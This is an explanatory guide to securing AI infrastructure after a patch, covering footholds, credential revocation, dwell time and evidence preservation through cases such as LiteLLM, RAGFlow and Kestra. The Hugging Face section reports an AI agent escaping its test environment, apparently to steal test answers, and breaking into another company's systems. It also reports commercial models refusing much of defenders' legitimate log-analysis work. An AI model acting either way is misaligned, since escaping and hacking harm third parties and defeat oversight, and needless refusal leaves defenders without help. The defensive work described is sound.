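# Securing an AI system after a vulnerability is patched: footholds, stolen credentials and dwell time

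## Why a patch does not remove an intruder

A patch is a new version of the code that a software maker publishes to fix a security flaw. Installing it stops anyone from breaking in through that flaw afterwards, but it does not remove an intruder who broke in earlier, copied the passwords on the machine and added their own login. Removing that intruder is separate work and usually takes longer. On an AI system, this work also extends well beyond the machine that had the flaw, because the software around a language model holds keys to many other services.

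In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for civilian federal agencies, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which gives those agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that the directive also requires a "forensic triage" of the affected systems to find out whether someone had already broken in. A blog post by the security vendor Elastio, *Patching Is Not Remediation. CISA Just Made That Federal Policy*, quotes CISA's explanation: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor."

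The agency had learned this from earlier cases. In April 2019 Pulse Secure, whose appliances let employees connect to an office network remotely, released a patch for a serious flaw. A year later CISA's *Continued Threat Actor Exploitation Post Pulse Secure VPN Patching* warned that intruders who had stolen credentials through the flaw could still enter a patched network if the victim had not changed those credentials. SecurityWeek quotes the agency on incidents in which intruders used stolen credentials months after the victim had patched. After the SolarWinds compromise, which the US government attributed to Russian foreign intelligence, CISA (2021) published separate Eviction Guidance to reduce the likelihood that the intruders kept a foothold.

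### How access outlives the flaw

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. An exploit is the code or technique an attacker uses to gain access through the weakness.

A foothold is anything an intruder leaves on a system that lets them return, such as an added login key, a scheduled task or an altered startup file. None of these depends on the original flaw, and a patch replaces only the vulnerable program's files, so the foothold remains. Some intruders even close the flaw themselves, which keeps rivals out and lets the machine pass a scan that checks only for that flaw. Security Magazine describes attacks on Citrix NetScaler appliances through a 2019 flaw, in which a backdoor named NOTROBIN deleted other intruders'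 tools and let in only the holder of a secret key.

A credential is any secret that proves identity to a system. AI systems mostly use API keys, long strings that let a program use a service and be billed for it. A stolen credential works without the original flaw because the service that receives it checks only whether it is valid, not how the sender got it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for one common type of credential, specifies that anyone who has a "bearer token" can use it without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. An API key for a model provider usually works the same way. Someone who copied one from a company's server can use it from their own laptop, sending requests to the provider without going through the patched server.

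Once a user has entered a password and passed any second check, the service starts a session by giving the browser a cookie or token that keeps the user logged in. This cookie or token may still work after the password is changed. Revoking a credential makes it stop working at the service that issued it. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes revoking sessions as the step that actually locks intruders out, and the one its author most often sees skipped. Refresh tokens, which obtain new short-lived access tokens without a new login, also need to be revoked, as do OAuth grants, which let one application act in another on behalf of a user or administrator, for instance to read a mailbox.

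Signing keys are worse to lose, because anyone who holds one can create new credentials. Attackers stole such keys from Microsoft SharePoint servers in 2025, and ComplexDiscovery's *SharePoint attackers are stealing the keys* notes that the compromise lasted past the patch, until the keys were changed.

Attackers can also steal credentials without a foothold. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws together called PHP2Shell. One variant let an outsider read a server's memory without running any code on the machine. That memory can hold other users' passwords, tokens and API keys. Infosecurity Magazine argues that if a server was exposed and unpatched once exploitation began, nobody can prove that nothing was read. A search for planted files there would find none, but that is weak evidence that nothing was stolen. A lack of suspicious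 activity in the weeks after the patch is weak evidence too, because thieves take credentials in bulk and someone has to sort them before using or selling them.

### What each part of an AI system holds

The AI gateway usually holds more secrets than any other part of an AI system. It is a server between a company's applications and the model providers that stores the provider keys and forwards requests. LiteLLM is a common one. Microsoft (2026) reported in August that an attacker had broken into a LiteLLM gateway and first read the settings of the running gateway process, where operators often put secrets. The settings contained provider keys, the gateway's master key and the connection string for its database. The attacker then used the connection string to copy the database's records of models and of "virtual keys", which the gateway issues to its own users. The attacker also added a login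 key to a service account and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft advises treating gateways as "Tier-0" secret stores, meaning systems whose loss endangers everything else. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that gateways can also hold cloud permissions and connections to internal systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to tools.

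The inference server runs the model, so it has a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on disk or in memory. It also has the prompts it is processing and usually a credential for the store it fetched the weights from. A company that only buys access to other firms' models has no such server.

A retrieval database contains the company's documents, split into passages that the system looks up and adds to a prompt. Anyone who copies the database gets everything the company loaded into it, such as contracts, support tickets and source code. The platform around the database may also hold keys. In a second case from Microsoft, an intruder in RAGFlow, a retrieval platform, planted a hook, which is code that runs whenever the program reaches a certain point. This hook ran when users entered their provider keys, so it could capture every key configured from then on.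 It also loaded again whenever the service started.

Workflow engines run scheduled or triggered tasks, such as a nightly import of documents. Because they are built to run commands, an intruder who can define a workflow can run almost anything. Microsoft's third case involved a workflow engine called Kestra. In that deployment, Kestra had access to the controls of Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. The intruder used those controls to read the settings of neighbouring containers, which may also contain secrets.

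An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending mail, editing files or querying a database. It needs a grant or key for each tool, and it often stores state, like notes from past sessions.

The build pipeline, the servers that turn source code into running software, holds credentials for publishing packages and deploying to the cloud. In March 2026, attackers targeted these credentials with a malicious release of the LiteLLM package. The packages were reportedly available for about 40 minutes and could expose cloud credentials, login keys, publishing credentials and other pipeline secrets, according to CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026). The security firm CloudSEK relays an FBI warning from July that the attackers are likely to use what they took long after the original intrusion. A separate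 malicious release from October 2026, LiteLLM 1.107.0, ran on build servers and developers' laptops and collected browser cookies, cloud credentials and the configuration of AI coding tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Model weights are normally kept in a cloud file store. Operators control who can read it through cloud roles, which are sets of permissions they attach to machines. Any machine whose role can read the store can copy the weights, even if its job doesn't involve them.

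### Three intervals on one timeline

A hypothetical company runs its own model and buys access to outside models through a gateway. The gateway holds 12 provider keys, a master key, 300 keys for internal users and a database password, for a total of 314 secrets on one machine. The gateway's cloud role can read the company's secret store and a 140 GB model file, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. An agent attached to the gateway has 4 OAuth grants.

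On day 0 the gateway's maker announces a flaw and publishes a patch. An intruder enters on day 1. The company installs the patch on day 3 and detects the intrusion on day 17. It revokes the last stolen credential on day 24, by which time it has also removed every foothold.

| Interval | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure window | Announcement, day 0 | Patch, day 3 | 3 days |
| Dwell time | Entry, day 1 | Detection, day 17 | 16 days |
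| Residual access | Patch, day 3 | Last revocation, day 24 | 21 days |

The exposure window is the time during which an attacker could reach the system and exploit the flaw. Someone often knows of the flaw before it is announced, so counting the window from the announcement can make it too short. *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report of the incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit at minus 7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out (Kutscher, 2026). On that average, the company would have a 10-day window and would have to search its logs from day −7.

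Dwell time is the time from an intruder's entry to detection, and it excludes the time victims then need to remove the intruder. Mandiant (2026) says its median rose to 14 days because some intruders remain undetected for longer. In the example, the company detected the break-in after 16 days, but the intruder still had a working credential for another 7. A manager who hears "dwell time, 16 days" may well conclude that the intruder was gone after 16 days.

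Residual access is the access an intruder keeps after the patch, through footholds or stolen credentials. Of the 21 days of residual access, 14 passed before anyone noticed the intruder and 7 were spent on the clean-up. Faster patching would have helped only if the company had patched before the intruder got in. Had it patched on day 2, the exposure window would have shrunk to 2 days and residual access would have grown to 22, but the intruder would still have been inside for 23 days in total. A company can therefore have a good patching record and still suffer a long intrusion. Someone judging the clean-up should ask for the date of the last revocation as well as the date of the patch.

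### What the company can get back

The company can remove footholds because they sit on machines it controls. It can delete them or, more safely, rebuild the machines from a clean copy, but finding them all is the hard part.

The service that issued a credential can revoke it without access to the intruder's copies. Every copy then stops working at once, including any the thief has sold. Revoking every credential the intruder may have copied requires a complete list, so the company in the example has to account for the 314 secrets on the gateway, the agent's 4 grants, and everything in the secret store that the gateway's role could read.

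The company cannot recall data or weights that an intruder has copied. If the intruder downloaded the 140 GB file, they can run the model on their own hardware, and no change on the company's side will stop them. The same is true of documents and stored conversations, although the company can still change any passwords written in them. The company can still investigate whether the copying took place, since a role's permission to read the file doesn't prove that anyone used the role to copy it, and then limit the harm.

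### The order of the tasks

The guidance accompanying CISA's June directive sets a timetable for the early steps, in hours from when the agency lists a flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a law firm's account, responders determine the scope within 2 hours. Between hours 2 and 24, they save the contents of memory and other data that a shutdown would erase, and then patch. They start containment between hours 6 and 24, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the intruder too early. Analysis follows, and a triage report is due by hour 72. If CISA had listed the invented company's flaw on day 1, a federal agency in its place would have owed that report on day 4, thirteen days before the company noticed anything.

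Preserving evidence comes before patching because patching often involves a restart, which can erase data in memory. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that when attackers exploited Ivanti's remote-access appliances in autumn 2026, the security firm Rapid7 told customers to preserve memory and logs before rebooting where feasible.

Infosecurity Magazine's plan for the first two weeks is more detailed on credentials, but it starts with the patch and has no step for saving evidence or removing footholds. Those omissions matter on AI systems. A company that entered new provider keys into the RAGFlow deployment while the hook was still in place would have given them to the intruder. At the deployment platform Zeabur, an intruder took a replacement key from a backup within hours. It is safer to revoke a dangerous credential at once and put its replacement only on a machine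 that is already clean, although this causes an outage in between.

The work then runs in this order, with urgent revocations moved forward as needed:

1. Save memory and logs from the affected machines.
2. Patch them or take them offline, and record how long each was exposed.
3. Decide whether anyone got in.
4. Remove the footholds, or rebuild the machines.
5. List every credential the intruder could reach from them.
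6. Revoke and replace those credentials, the most damaging first, and end open sessions.
7. Check the bills and logs of model services for use of stolen keys, and review each agent's grants and stored state.
8. Establish whether data or model weights left the system.
9. Test that the old credentials fail, watch for attempts to use them, and only then close the incident.

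## Deciding whether anyone got in before the patch

Finding no traces of an intruder doesn't prove that no one got in. The intruder may have left none, or they may have been lost when old logs were deleted. How strongly an empty search suggests that no one got in depends on how long the machine was exposed, how soon attackers began using the flaw, and how much of an intrusion the surviving records would have shown.

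### Reconstructing the exposure window

Investigators need a separate exposure window for each machine, because a company rarely patches all its servers at the same time. Infosecurity Magazine's plan includes recording these windows in the first two days, alongside the patching.

The window closes when the fixed code starts handling requests, which can be later than when it was installed. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*, a security vendor's guide to the PHP flaws of October 2026, warns that one server can have two builds of PHP, so the version an administrator checks on the command line may not be the one serving the website. Administrators also have to restart PHP's worker processes after the update. Taking a machine offline closes the window too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider this for any system they couldn't fix right away, according to Help Net Security's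 *PHP2Shell* (2026).

The start of the window is harder to set. Strictly, it is when the vulnerable version first becomes reachable, but the earliest code with the PHP2Shell flaws dates from PHP 5.4.0, released in 2012, and nobody has logs going back that far. Investigators need a later starting point, and the earliest known attack is a better choice than the public announcement.

PHP's developers released their fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but even a company that patched within a minute would have had four days of logs to search. Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that attract and record attacks, had picked up an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. Amazon could not tell whether it would have worked on a real system, but Hacktron advises reviewing activity from that date. News of the flaws also leaked before the release. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that on the evening of 20 October,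 Calif, one of the firms that found them, mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Fastly, which filters web traffic for its customers, saw a tool named after PHP2Shell scanning the internet ten hours before the fixes came out.

### How soon attackers arrive

Sysdig, a cloud-security firm, used honeypots to time the first attacks on Marimo, a programming notebook for data scientists. On 8 April 2026 an advisory described a flaw in Marimo that gave outsiders a command line on the server without a login. According to Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026), the first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes later. The attacker confirmed that the flaw worked, looked around, and took a file of fake credentials, all in under three minutes, and did not try to install a foothold. On a real server, the attacker would have had working cloud keys, and a search for planted files would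 have found nothing.

CISA added the Marimo flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). That was two weeks after the attack, so a company that follows CISA's triage timetable should not wait for a listing before it starts looking for signs of a break-in.

The other measurement concerns CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in LiteLLM's own code that let outsiders query the gateway's database without logging in. The April 2026 attack on this flaw was separate from the poisoned March and October releases and from the gateway intrusion that Microsoft reported in August. In *CVE-2026-42208*, Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, puts the first attempt 36 hours and 7 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database, which feeds many automatic alerts. LiteLLM's maintainers had posted the advisory on their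 own project page almost four days before that, so the attempt came more than five days after their posting. The attacker went directly to the tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings, but Clark saw no sign of anyone using stolen keys and describes the event as an attempt.

Both times are for the first attack on Sysdig's own decoys, and other servers may have been attacked sooner. Sysdig set up the Marimo decoys only after the advisory came out, so they could not have recorded any earlier attacks. But an exposed server was not certain to be exploited. Another 125 addresses probed the Marimo decoys in the first 12 hours without exploiting the flaw.

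Mandiant's mean of minus 7 days doesn't necessarily contradict Sysdig's figures, because a few very early attacks can lower a mean a lot. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after each is patched and a tenth 97 days before its patch, the mean is minus 7. Defenders therefore can't use Mandiant's estimate to determine when attacks on a particular flaw began.

### Saving the evidence

Restarts destroy evidence, and so does rebuilding images, because it replaces files an investigator would want to see. Hacktron is still right to tell administrators to rebuild as well. The table lists what to save on an AI system, starting with what disappears soonest.

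| Evidence | What it can show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, running programs, open connections | Code that never reached the disk, and outside machines in contact with the server | Restart or shutdown |
| A container's files and output | Files the intruder added or changed | Replacing the container |
| Web-server, proxy and gateway request logs | First contact, source addresses, unusual requests | Rebuilding, or automatic deletion |
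| Database logs | Bulk reads of the tables that hold keys, if query logging was on | Rebuilding, or automatic deletion |
| Cloud audit logs and login records | Use of the machine's role or its credentials from elsewhere | The cloud service's retention limit |
| Model providers' usage and billing records | Requests that never passed through the gateway | The provider's retention limit |

Responders should copy all this to storage that the suspect machine's credentials can't reach, since an intruder with those credentials may be able to delete it. They should also limit who can read the copies, because a memory image contains the same secrets as the server.

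Defenders need to switch off automatic log deletion on the day they detect an intrusion. Suppose the invented company from the timeline keeps logs for 30 days. When it detects the intruder on day 17, its logs go back to day −13, which covers the search period starting on day −7. If automatic deletion continues, the records from day −7 will be gone by the time the company finishes the clean-up on day 24.

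For PHP2Shell, Hacktron suggests looking for new or modified PHP files, unexpected administrator accounts, unusual outbound connections, and shell commands launched by the web server. The next section covers similar traces on AI servers. Minor malware alerts from the exposure window are also worth rechecking. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, reports that criminals who break in often hand the access to a second group that does the damage. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An alert closed as routine may therefore be the only record of the break-in.

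### How far back the logs must reach

*M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's incident investigations in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for both espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and use the access that comes with the job. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of investigations, up from 43% in 2024. Because the first evidence often comes from elsewhere, a search should include messages from outsiders, such as a model provider's warning about unusual spending that went to a mailbox nobody reads.

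These figures measure how long intruders stayed before detection in the cases Mandiant investigated. They exclude undetected intrusions, which may well be the longest, and victims who hired another firm or nobody at all, probably including many small companies running an AI gateway. The median also depends on the mix of cases. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment, so a year with fewer ransomware cases could raise the median even if every type of intruder behaved as before. Kutscher's announcement gives the sample size in hours of work, which doesn't show how many intrusions the 122-day figure is based on. The median is useful for deciding how long to keep logs, but a company can't use it to conclude that an intruder would have been detected by now.

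If a company keeps logs for 30 days and detects an intruder on the 122nd day of their stay, its oldest record is from day 92, so the logs are missing three-quarters of the intrusion, including the entry. Investigators can't see which machine the intruder entered through or which credentials they copied first, and they may mistake the oldest activity in the logs for the start of the intrusion. If they assume that every machine with no suspicious activity in those 30 days is clean, they could miss the one the intruder used in the first week. Comparing old backups can help show roughly when a planted file first appeared.

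Half of the espionage cases lasted 122 days or longer, so keeping logs for 90 days would miss at least the first 32 days of those intrusions. Kutscher describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM with dwell times of nearly 400 days, when the standard log retention is 90 days. He recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending those from network devices and virtualisation hosts to central storage.

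### When a theft leaves nothing to find

Keeping logs longer doesn't help if the attack never produced a distinctive record. For example, the security firm Wiz showed that the variant of PHP2Shell that reads memory could make a PHP process return pieces of its memory inside a session cookie, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The attack leaves no planted files, and the stolen data wouldn't appear in an ordinary request log because web servers don't usually log the cookies they send out.

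The incoming requests are hard to recognise as well. Fastly says there is no fixed string to search for, because the attack works by making a request fail at a precise moment. Through midday on 22 October, Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools with PHP2Shell in their name, about a third of which were labelled by their senders as defensive checks. Finding many such requests in a log doesn't prove that anyone stole anything, and an attacker who did had no reason to use a tool named after the flaw.

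For the same reason, early reports of no breaches were weak evidence that nobody had got in. Cybernews' *Millions of PHP attacks recorded as new unpatched vulnerability discovered* cites millions of attempts by early 22 October and quotes the security firm Sophos, which had found no evidence of a successful compromise. Researchers can confirm an attack that drops files or starts programs, but one that only reads memory leaves little evidence. Infosecurity Magazine later described an intrusion in which an attacker combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take control of Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Inside one network with ties to the US government, the attacker decrypted a service account's password and then tried passwords against every user account.

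### What an intruder can do in a few days

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was hacked in July 2026, and the intrusion left an unusually detailed record. The intruder was an AI agent running on OpenAI models. OpenAI had been testing the agent's hacking skills when it escaped from the test environment, apparently to steal the answers to the test. It got into Hugging Face through the system that processes uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

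Hugging Face's later summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That is about four and a half days, or some 160 actions an hour. The agent spent part of this time on other companies' machines. Hugging Face says it spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, in a passage quoted by the forum user skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July alone. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but an agent that can make thousands of attempts needs only a few to succeed.

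Two and a half days is less than a fifth of Mandiant's median dwell time, but it was long enough for the agent to reach the company's internal network and source-control systems. A short exposure window is therefore a poor guide to how much an intruder could have taken. The damage to customers was limited in this case. Hugging Face found that the agent had accessed five datasets, all apparently connected to the test, and some operational records about searches.

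Few victims will be able to reconstruct an intrusion this fully. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agent's own logs from an outside machine it had been using and matched them against the platform's logs. A victim with only its own logs will usually see less, and even Hugging Face's count includes only the actions its staff could recover.

### Commercial models refused to read the attack logs

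Hugging Face used language models to sort through the recorded actions and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The staff had to submit large numbers of real attack commands for analysis, and with the first models they tried, the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Fortune identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

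The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns responders not to assume their tools will work on real attack material.

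This is one company's experience, and providers may since have changed how they treat such requests. A team can easily test its chosen model in advance by giving it the logs of an old incident and seeing whether it refuses. The team should also compare some of the model's findings with the raw logs, because an attacker writes part of what appears in them and can plant false leads. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in its case.

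### When to assume compromise without proof

Clark says operators should treat any LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from the internet on a vulnerable version as compromised, and change every virtual key, master key and provider credential in it, even if there is no confirmation that data was taken. Sysdig gives similar advice for Marimo "as a precaution".

A general version would apply to any machine that meets three conditions:

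- Outsiders could reach it.
- It was still vulnerable when attacks may already have begun.
- The flaw could expose secrets or let someone run commands.

The system's owner should then assume that every credential stored on it or reachable from it has been stolen. If the flaw let attackers run commands, the owner should also assume they left a foothold.

A complete record stored on another machine is a good reason to make an exception, if the attack would have had to appear in it. Firewall logs would be enough if they showed that no outside address connected to the server during the exposure window. An ordinary request log would not be enough for PHP2Shell.

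A team can act on the assumption that a breach occurred, but the incident record should distinguish assumed breaches from confirmed ones, particularly if customers or regulators will read it. ConsumerAffairs' *Critical PHP flaws prompt urgent warning for website owners* notes that the disclosure of a flaw does not establish that a particular website was breached.

Infosecurity Magazine notes that changing every secret is slow and breaks programs that have old passwords written into them. It recommends changing only the credentials that were reachable from exposed machines, starting with those that could do the most damage. If a search finds no sign of a break-in, calculation can partly settle whether this is worth the money.

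### What a clean search is worth

Suppose a company puts the chance that someone got into its gateway at 20%. Its search finds 70% of intrusions and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such gateways, 200 have had an intruder, and the search misses 60 of them. The other 800 are clean, so 860 gateways pass the search and 60 of those have had an intruder:

$$P(\text{intruder} \mid \text{clean search}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8} = \frac{0.06}{0.86} \approx 7\%$$

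The search has cut the risk from 20% to 7%. If stolen credentials would lead to a loss of $200,000, the expected loss is still about $14,000. Rotating the credentials is worthwhile if it costs less than that and would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, perhaps because the thief has already used some of the keys, it should cost less than $7,000.

The result depends heavily on how good the search is:

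| Share of intrusions the search finds | Chance of an intruder after a clean search | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | $4,900 |
| 70% | 7.0% | $14,000 |
| 30% | 14.9% | $29,800 |
| 0% | 20.0% | $40,000 |

The bottom row roughly describes a flaw that only lets an attacker read memory. A search that finds nothing is then almost no evidence that nobody got in, so the company should decide as if it had never searched.

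Both percentages are guesses, and people who want to close an incident will tend to guess favourably. A team can check the 70% by having colleagues stage harmless break-ins on a test system and counting how many the search finds. The 20% is harder to estimate, but it should rise with the length of the exposure window and with reports of attacks on the same software.

The company can also change only some of its secrets. Of the 314 on the invented company's gateway, 300 are internal users' keys. If the other 14 account for 80% of the expected loss, changing them removes about $11,000 of that loss and costs $1,400, at $100 each. The company should therefore change those 14 even after a search that finds no sign of a break-in, and can decide about the users' keys later.

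## Finding and removing footholds in AI infrastructure

A patch doesn't remove an intruder's footholds, so defenders have to look for them separately. AI servers have more hiding places than an ordinary web server because they also load models, run workflows and keep settings in databases. Microsoft's three cases from August 2026 show what intruders left on such servers, although Microsoft inferred some of the steps rather than observing them.

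### The LiteLLM gateway

Microsoft infers "with high confidence" that the intruder in the gateway attack reported in August entered through the gateway's exposed interface. The evidence fits a combination of two known flaws. One lets a logged-in user run commands through a function for testing connections to MCP servers. The other, in the Starlette web library, can let an outsider bypass the login.

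Microsoft observed the gateway process starting shells and Python commands, which it doesn't need to forward requests. These commands read the process environment (the settings Linux passes to a program when it starts) and picked out entries that looked like keys, tokens or passwords. They could send the results out in three ways, so blocking one would not have stopped the theft. A later command took the database connection string from the same environment and used it to copy the tables of models and virtual keys.

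The intruder then left several footholds. The most durable was a key added to a service account's list of authorised logins for SSH, which lets anyone with the matching private key log in to the Linux machine remotely without a password. The intruder also created scheduled tasks, ran programs from hidden temporary files under the names of ordinary system services, and set up loops that relaunched them. The intruder marked some folders immutable, a Linux setting that prevents even an administrator from deleting them until someone removes the mark. A clean-up script that ignores errors could finish and leave those files in place.

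Updating LiteLLM removes none of this, and replacing its container may not be enough. Microsoft recorded a command that loaded a kernel module to speed up cryptocurrency mining. Containers on a machine normally share its kernel, and loading a module requires administrator rights over that kernel. An intruder who can load one can probably change the host too, so the host also needs rebuilding.

The intruder also looked for other people's mining software and deleted its scheduled tasks. A responder who finds one set of malware therefore can't conclude that there was only one intruder. An earlier intruder may have lost their foothold to the latest one but still have copies of the keys.

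### The RAGFlow hook

The first sign of trouble in the RAGFlow case came several days before the damage, when the server fetched a web address supplied by the attacker. This let the attacker confirm that the server would make outbound connections. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder later got in through the exposed application but low confidence about which flaw they used, and it lists several published candidates. An owner who has patched only one of these flaws can't be sure that the intruder's way in is closed.

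Once inside, the intruder's code found the RAGFlow folder, wrote a hidden file there and changed a startup file so that RAGFlow would load it. The hidden file contained a hook that wrapped the function that saves a user's model settings. Whenever someone added a provider, the hook copied the provider's name, model, API key and service address and sent them out. It suppressed its own errors, so the settings page kept working even when the theft failed. Some of the commands were cut off in Microsoft's records, and Microsoft worked out what they did from the repeated runs and the changed files.

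The hook can survive an update that overwrites only the files changed in the new release, because the altered startup file may not be among them. Replacing the container with one made from a clean image removes the hook, unless the application folder is on storage mounted from outside the container.

Whether a restart removes the hook depends on the system. Restarting a Docker container keeps its files, including the hook, whereas Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, normally replaces a failed container with a fresh one from the image. An administrator should check what a restart does on their system before relying on it.

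The most reliable check is to compare every file in the application folder with the official release of the same version. Searching for recently changed files is faster but less reliable, because an intruder can alter the modification dates. Provider keys that users entered before the hook appeared must also be revoked, because the intruder could already run code inside the program that handled them.

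### The Kestra workflows

Microsoft's report is inconsistent about how the Kestra intruder got in. In the text, Microsoft says with high confidence that the intruder used a particular login-bypass flaw, but in the summary table it says only that the flaw provides "relevant public vulnerability context". The table's version is safer to rely on.

Microsoft's monitoring records show the later steps. Kestra's worker process opened two shells in quick succession, and the second used Docker's controls to read the settings of the other running containers. Those settings can include cloud keys, database passwords and API tokens, so the flaw in Kestra also exposed the secrets of programs that were not vulnerable themselves. The intruder then started a renamed cryptocurrency miner. Later, a workflow fetched a script and ran it without saving it as a file. The workflow stored what it collected in Kestra's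 own key-value store, which workflows use for small pieces of data, so a responder who searched only the disk for stolen data would have missed it.

Microsoft describes no added login key or altered startup file in this case. The miner would have kept running after the shell closed but would not have come back after a restart. The intruder's access did allow longer-lasting footholds, though. A workflow engine normally keeps its workflow definitions in a database, so a malicious workflow would return once someone connected a newly built server to the old database. Control of Docker also lets an intruder start their own container, and usually amounts to administrator rights over the host. The owner should check for malicious workflows and extra containers, and rebuild the host.

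### Programs that leave no file behind

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy servers running LiteLLM, Langflow and other AI tools. One attacker started a miner through the same MCP testing function as in Microsoft's LiteLLM case, then deleted the miner's folder. Linux keeps a program's contents available while it runs, so the miner kept running with almost nothing on disk. The attack also returned a valid reply, so the connection test appeared to succeed.

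An administrator can look for signs of an intrusion by listing running programs whose files no longer exist. Linux usually lets the administrator copy such a program from its entry in the process list, which should happen before anyone stops it. A missing file isn't proof of an intrusion, since ordinary updates also replace the files of running programs.

An attacker put a miner on a Langflow decoy in a folder called `.claude`, the name that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code uses for its settings folder. Someone checking an AI server for strange files could easily overlook it, so responders should check what a folder contains and which program created it, even if the name is familiar.

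Wiz gives no attack counts, so its report doesn't show how common these methods are. GreyNoise, which also runs decoys, recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on servers imitating Ollama, a program for running models. A few automated scanners may account for most of the sessions, and a session doesn't mean a break-in succeeded. But with that much traffic, an exposed server could well have had more than one intruder.

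An AI program starting a shell is a useful sign in all these cases, because detecting it doesn't depend on a filename the attacker can change. Microsoft warns that a single match may be an administrator at work, and gives more weight to a shell combined with reads of secrets and unusual outbound connections. Checking for this activity only helps if monitoring was already on when it happened.

### What each foothold survives

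A restart ends running programs but leaves the disk unchanged. Replacing a container discards the old container's own files, but not attached storage, the host or any database. In the table below, a full rebuild means setting up a new machine from trusted sources and copying nothing from the old disk.

| Foothold | In-place update | Restart | New container | Full rebuild | Check that reveals it |
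|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login key (LiteLLM) | Survives | Survives | Survives if on the host or attached storage | Removed | Compare every account's authorised keys with an approved list |
| Scheduled task (LiteLLM) | Survives | Survives | Survives if on the host | Removed | List the tasks of every account and of the system |
| Program with no file (Wiz's decoys) | Usually survives | Removed, unless something relaunches it | Removed if it ran inside the container | Removed | List running programs whose files are gone |
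| Startup hook (RAGFlow) | Survives if the altered file isn't replaced | Survives if the container keeps its files | Survives only on attached storage | Removed | Compare application files with the official release |
| Malicious workflow (possible in Kestra) | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives if the old database is reconnected | Review each workflow's author, date and commands |
| Extra container (possible in Kestra) | Survives | Survives if set to restart | Survives, as it is separate from Kestra's | Removed | Compare running containers with the deployment files |
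| Altered model file or adapter | Survives | Survives | Survives if loaded from the same store | Survives if loaded from the same store | Compare hashes with a protected copy |
| Altered container image | Survives | Survives | Comes back with the image | Comes back if the same image is used | Compare the image's digest with the build record |

The last two rows are the most awkward, because the owner can reinstall the foothold while trying to remove it.

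### When the intruder installs the patch

If a company finds that its server already has the fixed version, an intruder may have installed it. The security firm Red Canary found this on cloud servers running Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs and had a critical flaw from 2023. *Patching for persistence* (Johns, Brook and Edmonds) reports that the intruder ran commands to explore dozens of machines and went further on a handful.

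On one server, the intruder changed the SSH settings to allow direct logins as administrator, then logged in that way to install malware called DripDropper. DripDropper altered scheduled tasks to keep one of the files it created running, and a second file enabled a shell for `games`, a rarely used account found on many Linux systems. Finally, the intruder downloaded two official ActiveMQ files containing the fix and replaced the vulnerable ones with them.

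A vulnerability scanner would correctly report that server as patched, so Johns and colleagues advise administrators to ask who applied a patch and why. In the invented company, the staff patched the gateway on day 3. If they had found the fixed version already there, with no record that a colleague had installed it, that alone would have been reason to investigate.

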